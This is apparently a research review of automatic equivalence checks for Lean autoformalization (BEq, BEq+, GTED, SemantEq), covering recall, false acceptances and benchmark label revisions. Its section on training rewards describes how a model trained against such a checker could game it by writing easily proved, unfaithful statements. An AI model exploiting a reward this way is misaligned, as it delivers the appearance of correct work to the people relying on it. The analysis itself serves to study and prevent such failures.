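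The second strategy can handle the running example, which BEqL would probably miss. When version 1 is the antecedent, `exact?` can match the two conclusions, but it then needs `K.Nonempty`, and the only related hypothesis is `K ≠ ∅`. `exact?` fills such gaps from the facts at hand and does not search the library again. In step 2 of BEq+, `apply thm_P` leaves three goals: that K is compact, that K is nonempty, and that f is continuous on K. The first and third are already hypotheses. For the second, a new call to `exact?` can find the lemma that links the two ways of writing the condition. The opposite direction works the same way, except that the first call to `exact?` may return Mathlib's extreme value theorem. If it does, BEq+ discards that proof and moves on to step 2.

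Step 3 is useful when the two conclusions differ and one must be derived from the other. Suppose the antecedent's conclusion is x = 2 and the goal is 2x = 4. BEq+ can add x = 2 to the known facts, substitute 2 for x, and prove the goal by arithmetic.

Poiroux and colleagues think BEq+ very likely recognizes more equivalent pairs than the original BEq. Its extra steps raised recall from 30.9% to 48.3% on ProofNetVerif, while the language model in BEq raised recall only from 67.1% to 72.9% on Liu and colleagues' 200 pairs. The comparison is indirect because Poiroux and colleagues did not run both checks on the same pairs, and pairs that `exact?` fails to prove leave more room for improvement. A stronger language model would also change the comparison, since GPT-5.6 Luna proved equivalences that BEq+'s fixed tactics had missed in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

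### Comparing whole systems

Researchers often use these checks to rank autoformalization systems. A check can miss many individual pairs and still work for ranking, as long as it misses them at similar rates for every system. Poiroux and colleagues tested this on ProofNet#, their version of ProofNet with corrected references. For each of 65 results from different combinations of models and methods, they compared the share of formalizations that people judged correct with the share that an automatic check accepted.

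| Automatic score | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share that type-checks | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| Share accepted by BEqL | 0.966 | 0.846 |
| Share accepted by BEq+ | 0.974 | 0.872 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures how often two scores rank a pair of systems in the same order. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement. If there are no ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.872 means BEq+ and the human judges ordered about 94% of the pairs the same way.

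Type-checking does worse because some models write well-formed Lean that doesn't match the original statement. On one half of the benchmark, 33.3% of the statements from Llemma 34B, an open model for mathematics, type-checked, against 24.6% from GPT-4-turbo. But the human judges found GPT-4-turbo more accurate (19.7% against 16.9%), and it also scored higher on BEq+ (12.6% against 9.3%).

The 65 results are not fully independent, because they come from five models and many differ only in how the system chose its final answer from a set of samples. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. If a newer model tends to phrase statements differently from the references, BEq+ could rank it too low, and the correlation among older models would not reveal the problem.

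A high correlation also doesn't make the BEq+ score an estimate of accuracy. The next table gives results on the other half of ProofNet#, where each model made either one attempt or 50. When a model made 50, a program discarded the statements that failed to type-check and selected the one whose wording was most like the rest.

| System | Judged correct by people | Accepted by BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
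| Llama 3 8B, one attempt | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Llemma 7B, one attempt | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, selected from 50 | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llemma 7B, selected from 50 | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o, selected from 50 | 45.1% | 23.4% |

The two columns rank the six systems in the same order, but the gaps between the systems differ. Sampling improved GPT-4o by 14.1 percentage points according to human judgment, but by only 4.9 according to BEq+. BEq+ therefore correctly shows that sampling helps, but greatly underestimates by how much.

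On ProofNet, the original BEq also ranks systems in the same order as human judgements but underestimates their accuracy. Liu and colleagues estimated the true accuracy of three variants of RAutoformalizer by combining their type-check rates with human judgements of a sample. The estimates were 16.0%, 18.9% and 31.8%, while BEq gave 11.5%, 12.3% and 23.3%. The two measures were much closer on Con-NF, a set of 961 theorems from a Lean formalization about an alternative set theory. There the estimates were 3.0%, 11.5% and 46.6%, and BEq gave 3.0%, 11.5% and 44.9%. Because the size of the underestimate depends on the benchmark, a correction factor measured on ProofNet would have inflated the scores on Con-NF.

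## How many equivalent pairs does the check miss?

On ProofNetVerif, BEqL has a recall of 30.9% and BEq+ has a recall of 48.3%, so each check misses more than half of the pairs with a positive label. Li and colleagues quote their precision on the same data as 100% and 98.0%, respectively, so an acceptance is very reliable on this dataset.

Poiroux and colleagues assembled ProofNetVerif from the translations they had judged by hand while comparing autoformalization methods. Each of its 3,752 entries holds an informal exercise from ProofNet, a reference formalization, a candidate from a language model, and a label marking the candidate as correct or wrong. They evaluated every candidate twice to reduce mistakes, and 1,142 are labelled correct. Based on the reported percentages, BEqL accepted about 350 of these and BEq+ about 550. BEq+ also accepted about 11 of the 2,610 candidates labelled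 wrong.

The label is based on comparing the candidate with the informal exercise, but BEq+ compares the candidate with the reference. So when the exercise is loosely worded or the reference is wrong, BEq+ can be right not to accept a pair that is counted as a miss in the published recall.

### Recall on other pairs

Recall also depends heavily on where the pairs come from. On the 200 pairs used to test the original BEq, `exact?` alone accepted 67% of the equivalent ones. BEqL, which is almost the same procedure, accepted equivalent pairs at less than half that rate on ProofNetVerif. Both sets use exercises from ProofNet, but different models wrote the candidates.

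Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran BEq on two more sets of formalizations in their GTED study. The translation model Herald formalized competition problems from the benchmark miniF2F and exercises from ProofNet. Four Lean experts reviewed the formalizations that compiled and judged 122 of 205 correct on miniF2F and 49 of 93 on ProofNet.

| Method | miniF2F: correct accepted (of 122) | miniF2F: wrong accepted (of 83) | ProofNet: correct accepted (of 49) | ProofNet: wrong accepted (of 44) |
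|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional equality | 44 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| BEq | 57 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Majority vote by DeepSeek-V3 | 66 | 9 | 29 | 8 |
| Text overlap (BLEU) | 79 | 22 | 34 | 13 |
| GTED | 71 | 9 | 31 | 10 |

BEq accepted 47% of the correct translations on miniF2F and only 16% on ProofNet, in both cases more than definitional equality did. The ProofNet figure is based on 49 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 29%. Even 29% is far below the 73% that BEq reached in its original test, which also used ProofNet exercises.

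Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the missed pairs to the limits of automated provers, noting that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading prover at the time, could prove only 7.45% of PutnamBench, a set of hard university competition problems. That figure is a poor guide to equivalence checking, because proving two versions of a theorem equivalent can be much easier than proving the theorem. For example, proving that versions 1 and 2 of the extreme value theorem imply each other takes only one library lemma.

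Faulty references probably explain part of the gap. The ProofNet references in the GTED study came from a Lean version that DeepSeek distributes with one of its provers. Poiroux and colleagues inspected the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, found formalization mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%), and wrote ProofNet# to correct them. A correct candidate is not equivalent to a wrong reference, so BEq should reject the pair, but the table above counts that as a miss. If the 49 references contained mistakes at the same rate, about 16 of BEq's 41 misses would be due to faulty references, leaving 25.

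### Scores instead of proofs

GTED is Liu, Zhu and colleagues' answer to low recall. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how similar two statements are, so a candidate can get partial credit when no proof is available. The calculation has three stages:

1. Lean's language server rewrites both statements in a standard form. It fills in types that the author left out, and a declaration such as `(f g : ℝ → ℝ)` becomes two separate ones.
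2. A program turns each statement into a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Brackets disappear, because the shape of the tree already shows what belongs together.
3. The program finds the cheapest series of edits that turns one tree into the other, divides its cost by the number of nodes in the larger tree, and subtracts the result from 1.

The classic version of this distance adds 1 for each node inserted, deleted or relabelled. GTED generalizes it so that some changes, such as renaming a variable, can add less. A statement passes if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

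This approach can score an equivalent statement lower than one with a different meaning. The tree for x + y = z has five nodes. Turning it into y + x = z takes two relabellings, so under the classic weights the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Turning it into x + y < z takes only one, for a score of 0.8. No threshold can therefore accept the equivalent statement and reject the other. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GTED wrongly penalizes y + x against x + y, and they plan to add low-weight rewrite rules drawn from basic theorems. An overlapping group has since published *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that scores similarity on both meaning and structure.

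GTED accepted more correct translations than BEq on both benchmarks, but on ProofNet about one in four of the translations it accepted was wrong. Its figures are also somewhat inflated, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues report results at the threshold that agreed best with the experts on the same pairs. BLEU, which only counts shared runs of text, had its threshold chosen the same way and matched GTED's accuracy on ProofNet, with 65 correct verdicts out of 93. GTED's advantage over BLEU is that its results depend less on the threshold.

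A score of this kind does not come with a proof of equivalence. When BEq accepts a pair, anyone can rerun the two proofs in Lean and inspect how they work. A reader cannot tell from a GTED score of 0.8 whether the remaining 0.2 reflects a difference in wording or a missing hypothesis. Scores may still help decide which unproved candidates a person should read first.

### The labels under review

Two groups have re-examined the positive labels in ProofNetVerif, and each concluded that many of those pairs are not equivalent.

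Of the 471 positive pairs in the test split that still type-check in a recent version of Lean, Li and colleagues changed 102 to "not equivalent". One exercise, from Rudin's analysis textbook, is to prove that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound. The reference states this for partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable, while four candidates state it for linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable. Rudin's ordered sets are linear, so these candidates are faithful to the book, and ProofNetVerif's label is right by its own standard. But the reference is more general, so Li and colleagues count the pairs as not equivalent.

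Yu and colleagues also gave reasons for disputing 340 of the 1,127 pairs. They found a material change in the conclusion or a predicate in 134 pairs, a different domain or structure in 111, different assumptions in 52, and different quantifiers or logical form in the other 43.

One of the disputed pairs formalizes the standard exercise of proving that a ring is commutative if x³ = x for every x. The candidate concludes that ab = ba for all a and b. The reference concludes `Nonempty (CommRing R)`, which means only that *some* commutative ring structure exists on the set R. Every nonempty set has one (for n elements, arithmetic modulo n works), so the reference's conclusion doesn't depend on the multiplication that the exercise is about. The pair is indeed not equivalent, but the error is in the reference.

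The next table shows how the revisions change BEq+'s recall. The counts marked "about" and the 43% are calculated from published percentages.

| Pairs | Labels | Positive pairs | Accepted by BEq+ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ProofNetVerif | Published | 1,142 | about 552 | 48.3% |
| Test pairs run by Li and colleagues | Published | 471 | 230 | 48.8% |
| The same test pairs | Revised by Li and colleagues | 369 | 228 | 61.8% |
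| Pairs run by Yu and colleagues | Published | 1,127 | about 486 | 43% |
| The same pairs | Revised by Yu and colleagues | 787 | about 478 | 60.7% |

BEq+ accepted the same pairs before and after each revision of the labels, so its recall rose only because fewer pairs were labelled equivalent. Under the published labels, it missed 241 equivalent test pairs. Li and colleagues relabelled 100 of those as not equivalent, so about two-fifths of the apparent misses came from the labels. By Yu and colleagues' standard, the share is about half. BEq+ still misses 38% or 39% of the remaining equivalent pairs, depending on the standard.

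Both revisions call for caution because they come from groups with a competing method. Li and colleagues reviewed 88 of the 102 relabelled pairs because no setting of their own search had accepted them and their proof auditor had certified at most one direction of each. The other 14 came from a language model's screen and from manual rulings. A person made every final decision, but a review that starts from a tool's failures can easily reclassify them as correct rejections and is unlikely to find pairs the tool wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues also did not revisit the negative labels, so they would have missed any equivalent pairs among them. They say at least eight of the changes reflect their stricter criterion rather than an error in the benchmark. The recall of their own search rose from 51.4% to 65.6%, a slightly larger increase than BEq+'s.

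Yu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra propose a classification for each pair, which people then reviewed. They did not use the verdicts of their own checker, ACE, to assign the labels. Even after the revision, ACE had lower recall than BEq+, certifying only 56.5% to 58.6% of the 787 remaining pairs as equivalent. However, their labeling criterion focuses on domains, assumptions and conclusions. ACE also compares these, so it found a difference in more than 80% of the disputed pairs.

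The two revised figures for BEq+ are within about a percentage point of each other, which is mildly reassuring. But the sets overlap and the criteria differ, so neither figure independently confirms the other. A review by people who have not developed a checker themselves would be more convincing.

### Why a search fails on an equivalent pair

None of these papers counts BEq+'s misses by cause, but their examples show several ways a search can fail.

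The statements may use different types. Li and colleagues give this pair, in which `↑n` is the natural number n converted to an integer:

```
∀ n : ℕ, P ↑n
∀ z : ℤ, 0 ≤ z → P z
```

One formalization might state P for every natural number, and a second for every nonnegative integer z. Both mean that P holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on. To derive the second from the first, a proof has to convert z to the natural number `z.toNat`, apply the first statement to that number, and then use a library theorem to show that converting back gives z. Because `z.toNat` doesn't appear in the goal, a search that mainly matches the first statement against the goal is unlikely to try it.

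A check can also miss an equivalent pair when one statement names a definition and the other spells it out. An element x of a ring is nilpotent if some power of it is zero. One reference in ProofNetVerif assumes `IsNilpotent x`, while its candidate assumes `∃ n : ℕ, x ^ n = 0`. The second condition is the definition of the first, so a two-way proof check may well prove this pair equivalent. But Yu and colleagues report that ACE misses it, because ACE treats the n in the spelled-out version as an extra variable and finds no counterpart for it.

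When two phrasings do not unfold to each other, the search needs a theorem that connects them, and the library may not have one. Without `Set.nonempty_iff_ne_empty`, for example, BEq would itself have to prove the link between versions 1 and 2 of the extreme value theorem, and it could not use `by_contra`, the natural tactic. Li and colleagues note that a library may also state such a link in only one direction.

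Some proofs have to build a new object before they can use the formalization they assume. The first problem of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions f from the positive reals to the positive reals that satisfy f(x·f(y)) = y·f(x) and tend to zero as x grows. The reference uses a type that contains only positive reals. Li and colleagues also wrote a variant about functions on all the reals, with the hypothesis that f is positive at positive inputs. To derive the reference from this variant, their proof extends f to a function F on all the reals by setting F to 0 at inputs that aren't positive. It then shows that F meets the variant's conditions and carries the conclusion back to f. The proof takes dozens of lines of Lean, and none of BEq+'s fixed steps would define F.

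Limits on the search also matter, though less than one might expect. Li and colleagues describe two formalizations of an olympiad problem about the average of 90 terms, one that divides the sum by 90 and one that divides each term. Two library equations connect them, and the group's search proves them equivalent when allowed to chain two rewrites but fails at its default limit of one. On 407 equivalent pairs, BEq+ ran through its fixed tactics in a median of one second and at most 74 seconds, so a longer time limit would not have helped it. More computing time also did little for Li and colleagues' search. The way the language model samples proofs has some effect on BEq. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that switching from beam search to random sampling raised the number of accepted pairs from 53 to 58 on miniF2F but left it at 8 on ProofNet.

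Finally, verdicts can change with the version of Lean. BEq+ accepted 61.4% of those 407 pairs under Lean 4.8 and 60.2% under a release candidate of Lean 4.30, a difference of about five pairs. Lean's developers had retired the tactic `simp_all_arith!` between the two versions, so Li and colleagues had to replace it with its current spelling. Another 149 of the 1,452 test pairs did not type-check under the newer version, so no check was run on them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 4,088 proof directions under Lean 4.28.1, and 62 of the resulting files no longer compiled under the release candidate. Li and colleagues counted each of those as a rejection.

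### How to read a failure

All these failures end with no proof, which is also the result for versions that really differ, such as versions 1 and 3. To report a difference with certainty, a program would need a separate proof that the statements differ.

Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so when BEq+ fails on two true statements, it has missed a proof that exists. Such a proof can ignore the antecedent, but some of the missed pairs also have proofs that use it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for the 407 equivalent pairs and strictly audited how each proof used the antecedent. With the best prompt, 330 pairs passed in both directions. BEq+ had accepted 245, so at least 85 of the 162 pairs it missed have proofs that passed the audit.

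It is easy to read too much into these failures, as a study of translation between proof assistants shows. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) asked five language models to translate formal statements between Lean and three other proof assistants, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. For miniF2F, 322 translations into Lean type-checked. Each was compared with the existing Lean statement using a version of BEq that replaces the language model with fixed tactics, which accepted 174 (54.0%). The abstract presents this as evidence that type-checking can substantially overestimate fidelity, but the body of the paper treats the other 148 only as pairs whose equivalence the search did not establish.

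Nobody labelled these translations by hand, so the 54.0% measures neither the check's recall nor the models' accuracy. If the check missed equivalent pairs at the rate BEq+ does on Li and colleagues' revised test set, 174 acceptances would imply about 280 equivalent translations, or 87% of the total. That rate may well not carry over to other pairs, but the calculation shows that the true share of equivalent translations could be much higher than 54.0%. The differences between models are just as hard to interpret. The check accepted 62 of 74 translations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10 of 29 from GPT-5.5, but a model whose statements are worded less like the references would score lower even if they were equally faithful.

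Wu and colleagues also looked at which directions failed. In 132 of the 148 cases, the search proved neither direction. In the other 16, it derived the translation from the reference but not the reverse, which they consider consistent with translations that weaken the original, though it is also consistent with an incomplete search. Of the 162 equivalent pairs that BEq+ missed among Li and colleagues' pairs, it proved neither direction in 133 (82%). Of the 102 relabelled or withdrawn pairs that it did not accept, it proved neither direction in 76 (75%). Failure in both directions was therefore, if anything, slightly more common among the equivalent pairs.

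A failure is some evidence that a pair is not equivalent, but its strength depends on how many of the candidates are equivalent. On Li and colleagues' revised test set, BEq+ left 1,065 pairs unaccepted, and only 141 of them (13%) were equivalent, because most candidates in that set are wrong. Suppose a better autoformalizer produced 1,000 candidates, 900 of them equivalent to their references, and BEq+ kept the same error rates. It would fail to accept about 344 equivalent candidates and 99 inequivalent ones, so more than three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. As autoformalizers improve, a rejection by the same check becomes weaker evidence that the candidate is wrong. When there is no reference and a program groups sampled candidates by agreement, the same misses can split one group of equivalent statements into several.

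## When does the check accept statements that differ?

A two-way proof check can wrongly accept a pair of statements even though both proofs are valid. If two statements can each be proved from the library alone, each implies the other, whatever they mean. A pair of proofs is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if each proof derives the content of its goal from the other statement. BEq, BEqL and BEq+ try to ensure this by limiting the tactics and looking for the other statement's name in the proof, but several kinds of proof meet both restrictions without deriving the goal's content that way.

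### The library proves the goal alone

Li and colleagues traced two of BEq+'s false acceptances on ProofNetVerif step by step. One of them comes from an exercise on multiplication modulo n:

```
theorem reference (n : ℕ) (a b c : ZMod n) :
  (a * b) * c = a * (b * c)

theorem candidate (n : ℕ) (a b c : ℕ) :
  (a * b) % n * (c % n) % n = a * b * c % n
```

The reference states that multiplication is associative in `ZMod n`, Lean's type for the integers modulo n. The candidate states that, for natural numbers, replacing ab and c by their remainders (written with `%` in Lean) before multiplying them doesn't change the remainder of the product. Both sides of the candidate's equation group the factors as (ab)c, so it doesn't state associativity.

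BEq+ nevertheless derives the reference from the candidate. Slightly simplified, the proof is:

```
convert candidate using 0
simp_all_arith!
noncomm_ring
```

At depth 0, `convert` doesn't match any parts of the two statements. It cites the candidate and leaves one goal, that the reference and the candidate are equivalent as propositions. The simplifier can prove the candidate, the remainder identity, by itself, so it reduces this goal to the reference, which states associativity. `noncomm_ring` then proves associativity from the laws of rings. The opposite direction starts with the same two steps and is also left with associativity, which it proves by citing the reference. The reference is therefore used only to prove itself, and the simplifier again proves the candidate without it.

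Searching the proof for the antecedent's name would not have stopped this proof. BEq+ runs this search only after its first call to `exact?`, and its other strategies insert the name themselves. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of BEq+ have since reported related false acceptances. One that Simon Sorg found led them to add a guard, which is now on by default.

### The proof cites the antecedent but doesn't need it

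Even a rule that every proof must name the antecedent is easy to satisfy:

```
theorem thm_P : Nat.Prime 5 := by
  sorry

theorem thm_Q : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  have unused := thm_P
  exact irrational_sqrt_two
```

The `have` line introduces the fact that 5 is prime, but the last line does not use it. BEq permits both tactics. Liu and colleagues found no false acceptances by BEq on their 200 labelled pairs, but BEq's rules do not exclude this proof.

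BEq+ can produce such proofs without any language model. The other pair that Li and colleagues traced formalizes an exercise from Rudin's textbook, in which A and B are closed sets in a metric space. The reference assumes that A and B are disjoint and concludes that they have disjoint open neighbourhoods, which Mathlib writes as `SeparatedNhds A B`. The candidate assumes `A ∩ B = ∅` and concludes only `Disjoint A B`, so it amounts to the claim that disjoint sets are disjoint. The two proofs, again simplified, are:

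```
-- Candidate from reference
have hdisj : Disjoint A B :=
  Set.disjoint_iff_inter_eq_empty.mpr h
have hsep := reference A B hA hB hdisj
exact hsep.disjoint

-- Reference from candidate
have this : Disjoint A B := by
  apply_rules [candidate]
exact NormalSpace.normal A B hA hB this
```

In the proof of the candidate, the reference requires a proof that A and B are disjoint. The first step provides one, `hdisj`, which already proves the goal. The rest of the proof derives disjoint neighbourhoods from disjointness, then uses them to derive disjointness again.

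The proof of the reference doesn't use the candidate. The tactic `apply_rules` tries the theorems it is given, but it can also use any available hypothesis, and the reference already assumes that A and B are disjoint. The candidate's name therefore appears in the script but not in the proof term that the kernel checks. The last line cites a Mathlib theorem that contains the whole exercise.

Searching the proof term instead of the script would catch this case, but not the other one, in which the proof term refers to the antecedent without needing it. To catch both, a program would have to determine what the antecedent contributes to the proof.

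Poiroux and colleagues give a similar example as typical of BEq+'s false acceptances. The reference states that if an integer a divides an integer b in the Gaussian integers (the numbers x + yi with x and y integers), then a divides b in the ordinary integers. The candidate states that if a divides b, then a divides b. Applying the candidate to the goal "a divides b" leaves the same goal, which the simplifier can then prove with library facts. Poiroux and colleagues blame the use of simplification after BEq+ has matched the conclusions.

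### The hypotheses contradict each other

A statement whose hypotheses cannot all hold is true whatever its conclusion. Suppose a candidate for the extreme value theorem requires K to be both nonempty and empty:

```
theorem vacuous (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hemp : K = ∅) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  simp_all
```

The simplifier replaces K with ∅ in `hne`, obtains the false claim that the empty set is nonempty, and closes the goal. It would do the same for any conclusion. Real cases are less obvious. For example, a model might translate "x lies between a and b" correctly but add a separate hypothesis that b is less than a.

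Contradictory hypotheses make only one direction trivial to prove. `vacuous` can't help prove version 1, because its hypotheses can't all be satisfied. The prover therefore has to prove version 1 on its own, which it can do here because Mathlib contains the extreme value theorem. If the reference were a statement the prover couldn't prove on its own, the check would correctly fail.

If the reference is the one with contradictory hypotheses, the check accepts any candidate that the prover can prove. Li and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found statements with no content because their hypotheses were contradictory, as well as missing hypotheses and altered domains.

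### One statement has an extra claim

In all the examples so far, at least one direction makes no real use of the antecedent. A proof can also rely on the antecedent for most of its goal and still connect two statements that differ. Here the candidate is the extreme value theorem with the added claim that K is closed:

```
theorem thm_Q (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
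    (∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x) ∧ IsClosed K := by
  constructor
  · exact thm_P K f hK hne hf
  · exact hK.isClosed
```

`constructor` splits the goal into its two parts. The reference, `thm_P`, proves the part about the maximum, and a library lemma about compact sets proves the other. The proof in the opposite direction only discards the added claim. Deleting `thm_P` would break the proof, so a test of whether the antecedent is needed would also accept this pair. To find the problem, a program has to test separately whether each part of the goal needs `thm_P`.

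An extra claim was the most common defect among the ProofNetVerif pairs that Li and colleagues relabelled as not equivalent. They also constructed pairs to provoke false acceptances, and BEq+ accepted all 18 pairs with an extra claim and all four with contradictory hypotheses.

Whether the addition matters depends on its content. Few people would object to a superfluous remark that K is closed. But the same proof pattern also works when the candidate *omits* part of the reference. If an exercise asks for a proof of two facts and the candidate states only one, the check will accept it whenever the prover can prove the other. So how much a candidate can add or omit without detection depends on the strength of the prover.

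### How often this happens

Yu and colleagues built 50 pairs of unrelated, provable statements, and BEq+ accepted between 94% and 96% of the pairs as equivalent. They designed the pairs to provoke this error, so the rate doesn't estimate how often it occurs in practice, but it does show that BEq+'s restrictions offer almost no protection once its tactics can prove both statements.

The error is rare on ordinary pairs. Yu and colleagues ran BEq+ with its standard tactics on 2,236 inequivalent ProofNetVerif pairs, and it accepted only 2 (about 0.1%). The original evaluation by Poiroux and colleagues implies about 11 false acceptances among 2,610 pairs (0.4%), and Li and colleagues counted 8 among 832 (1.0%), using the published labels. The rates may differ partly because the groups used different subsets and, in some cases, different versions of Lean. The guard since added to BEq+ may also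 explain some of the difference.

Two facts explain the contrast with the 50 constructed pairs. First, most of the routes above require the prover to prove at least one of the statements, or a substantial part of it, without help, and BEq+'s fixed tactics can prove few of ProofNet's exercises from scratch. Second, many wrong candidates are false, so no prover can derive them from a true reference.

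The results by length of the reference fit this explanation. Poiroux and colleagues divided ProofNetVerif into three parts of roughly equal size:

| Length of the reference | Precision of BEq+ | Recall of BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 115 characters | 97.1% | 62.5% |
| 115 to 165 characters | 99.2% | 41.0% |
| Over 165 characters | 100.0% | 29.6% |

Nearly all the false acceptances were among short statements, which tend to be easier to prove. The associativity pair and the Gaussian-integer pair are both examples. The proportion of wrong candidates may also vary with statement length, which could explain part of the trend, and the published figures don't rule this out.

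The 98% precision on ProofNetVerif is therefore weak evidence of how precise the check would be on easy theorems. Autoformalizing the opening chapter of an algebra textbook, where a simplifier can prove most of the results, would produce pairs much more like the 50 constructed ones.

### Stronger provers accept more wrong pairs

When Yu and colleagues added the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to BEq+, the check accepted about 64 more of the 787 undisputed equivalent pairs and 14 more of the 2,236 inequivalent pairs. Roughly 18% of the added acceptances were wrong, compared with 0.4% of those from the standard tactics.

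A stronger prover produces more false acceptances because whatever the antecedent leaves unproved is an ordinary theorem. The prover must prove the extra claim if a candidate has one, or both statements in full if they are unrelated. A stronger prover can do this more often, and it cannot tell a difference in wording from a difference in meaning unless someone specifies how to distinguish them.

The effect can be much larger. Li and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could prove both directions for about 40% of 104 non-equivalent pairs when the prompt asked only for a valid proof. Those pairs were unusually close in meaning, because people had originally labelled them all as faithful.

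A larger library has the same effect as a better prover, so BEq+ may accept a pair next year that it rejects this year, even with the same tactics.

The check could first attempt each goal without the antecedent and refuse the direction if that succeeds, but this works only with a weak prover. A prover that could solve most undergraduate exercises would prove most references and most faithful candidates without the antecedent, so the check would refuse nearly all the pairs it should accept. Keeping the prover weak avoids both the false acceptances and these false refusals, but recall stays low, as it already is for BEqL and BEq+.

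### The check as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces candidates, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. Li and colleagues cite StepFun-Formalizer, a model that translates theorems into Lean, as an example where an automatic evaluator supplies the score.

The false acceptance rates above don't apply to models trained against the check. The models that wrote the ProofNetVerif candidates had not been trained against BEq+, so they exploited its weaknesses only by accident. Training against the check can make these rare false acceptances common.

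The risk is greatest for theorems that the model cannot yet translate. If none of its samples are faithful, every sample that earns the full reward is a false acceptance, and training can only reinforce the error. A model that learned to write easily proved statements in such cases would see its reward keep rising even though the statements were unfaithful. If some samples are faithful, a false acceptance earns no more than they do, so training doesn't favour it over them.

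*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that translates research-level theorems and their proofs into Lean, built on an open-weight language model with 119 billion parameters. Jana and colleagues object that most such models are trained only on whether Lean accepts their output, so a valid proof of the wrong theorem counts as a success. Their reward therefore combines several checks, including a semantic score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a reference formalization is available during training. These values match a two-way check that scores each direction separately and gives half credit when only one succeeds.

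No answer earns 0, and an answer that Lean rejects earns 0.05. For the rest, the reward depends on the semantic score and on whether the proof is complete:

| | Semantic score 0 | Semantic score 0.5 | Semantic score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Complete proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | above 0.90 |

Partial credit lets the model learn even when none of its attempts fully succeeds. A candidate that follows from the reference but is too weak to imply it is often nearly right, and an all-or-nothing reward would give it the same score as nonsense.

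The table also shows that a complete proof of a wrong statement, which should earn 0.30, earns more than 0.90 if the semantic check accepts the statement in both directions. A faithful statement of a hard theorem earns only 0.50 until the model can prove it. The model can therefore earn nearly twice as much by proving an easy wrong statement that passes the check as by writing a correct statement and leaving its proof unfinished.

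Half credit can reward an empty statement. `True` is trivial to prove, so any reference implies it. A check that gave half credit for every provable direction would therefore award the candidate `True` 0.60, again more than the 0.50 for a faithful statement with an incomplete proof. Giving no credit for goals that automation can prove without the antecedent would fix this, but if the theorem itself is easy, faithful candidates would lose credit too, and the model would learn nothing from that theorem. A designer could instead leave easy theorems out of the training set or score them by another method.

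Jana and colleagues report that, after training, AIProver produced a semantically correct result within four attempts for 36.7% of theorems with no public Lean formalization, up from 15.7%. A result is correct if it is faithful to the informal theorem, which they say requires a judge to assess, so the gain is some evidence that the model did not merely learn to exploit its reward. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the semantic score, because training also included supervised fine-tuning on matched informal and formal texts and an automated redesign of the software around the model. Having people label a sample of the rewarded statements at several points during training would show directly whether the share of false acceptances was growing.

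## Which proofs should count as evidence of the same meaning?

BEq and BEq+ limit how a program may search for a proof, so their precision depends partly on the prover being weak. The alternative is to let any prover write the proof and then judge the finished proof term by rules fixed in advance. Those rules have to distinguish a proof that reaches the goal by rewording the antecedent from one that proves the goal some other way.

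*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how faithfully models formalize statements in Lean, uses a simple rule of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote proofs of P ↔ Q, and a fixed program accepted a proof only if each direction used its hypothesis and the proof contained no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rule excludes proofs that ignore the hypothesis, but not proofs that use it without needing it, such as the earlier one that went from disjoint sets to disjoint neighbourhoods and back. *Beyond Compilation* therefore treats a checked equivalence as showing that two statements have the same truth conditions, which is evidence that both make the source's claim but doesn't establish it.

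Li and colleagues propose a stricter relation, SemantEq. It allows four kinds of step, each meant to change a statement's form without adding mathematical content. Two statements are equivalent under SemantEq when a chain of these steps leads from each to the other.

### The four steps

Write C[φ] for a statement with one occurrence of φ singled out, and C[φ'] for the same statement with φ' in that place. An atom is an equation or a predicate applied to something, such as `IsCompact K`. Π stands for an initial part of the quantifiers and hypotheses at the front of a statement. The arrow ⇝ means "one step leads to". Slightly simplified, the steps are:

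```
Logical rearrangement
  C[φ]        ⇝  C[φ']             same atoms, equivalent by logic alone

Bridge rewriting
  C[u]        ⇝  C[v]              the library states u = v or u ↔ v

Change of variables
  S           ⇝  ∀ y : D, S        y is a new variable
  Π ∀ x : D, φ  ⇝  Π φ[t/x]        t is an object of type D

Structural weakening
  C[φ ∧ ψ]    ⇝  C[φ]
  C[φ]        ⇝  C[φ ∨ ψ]
  C[φ[t/x]]   ⇝  C[∃ x : D, φ]
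  Π φ         ⇝  Π (ψ → φ)
  Π (ψ → φ)   ⇝  Π φ               Π already implies ψ by logic alone
```

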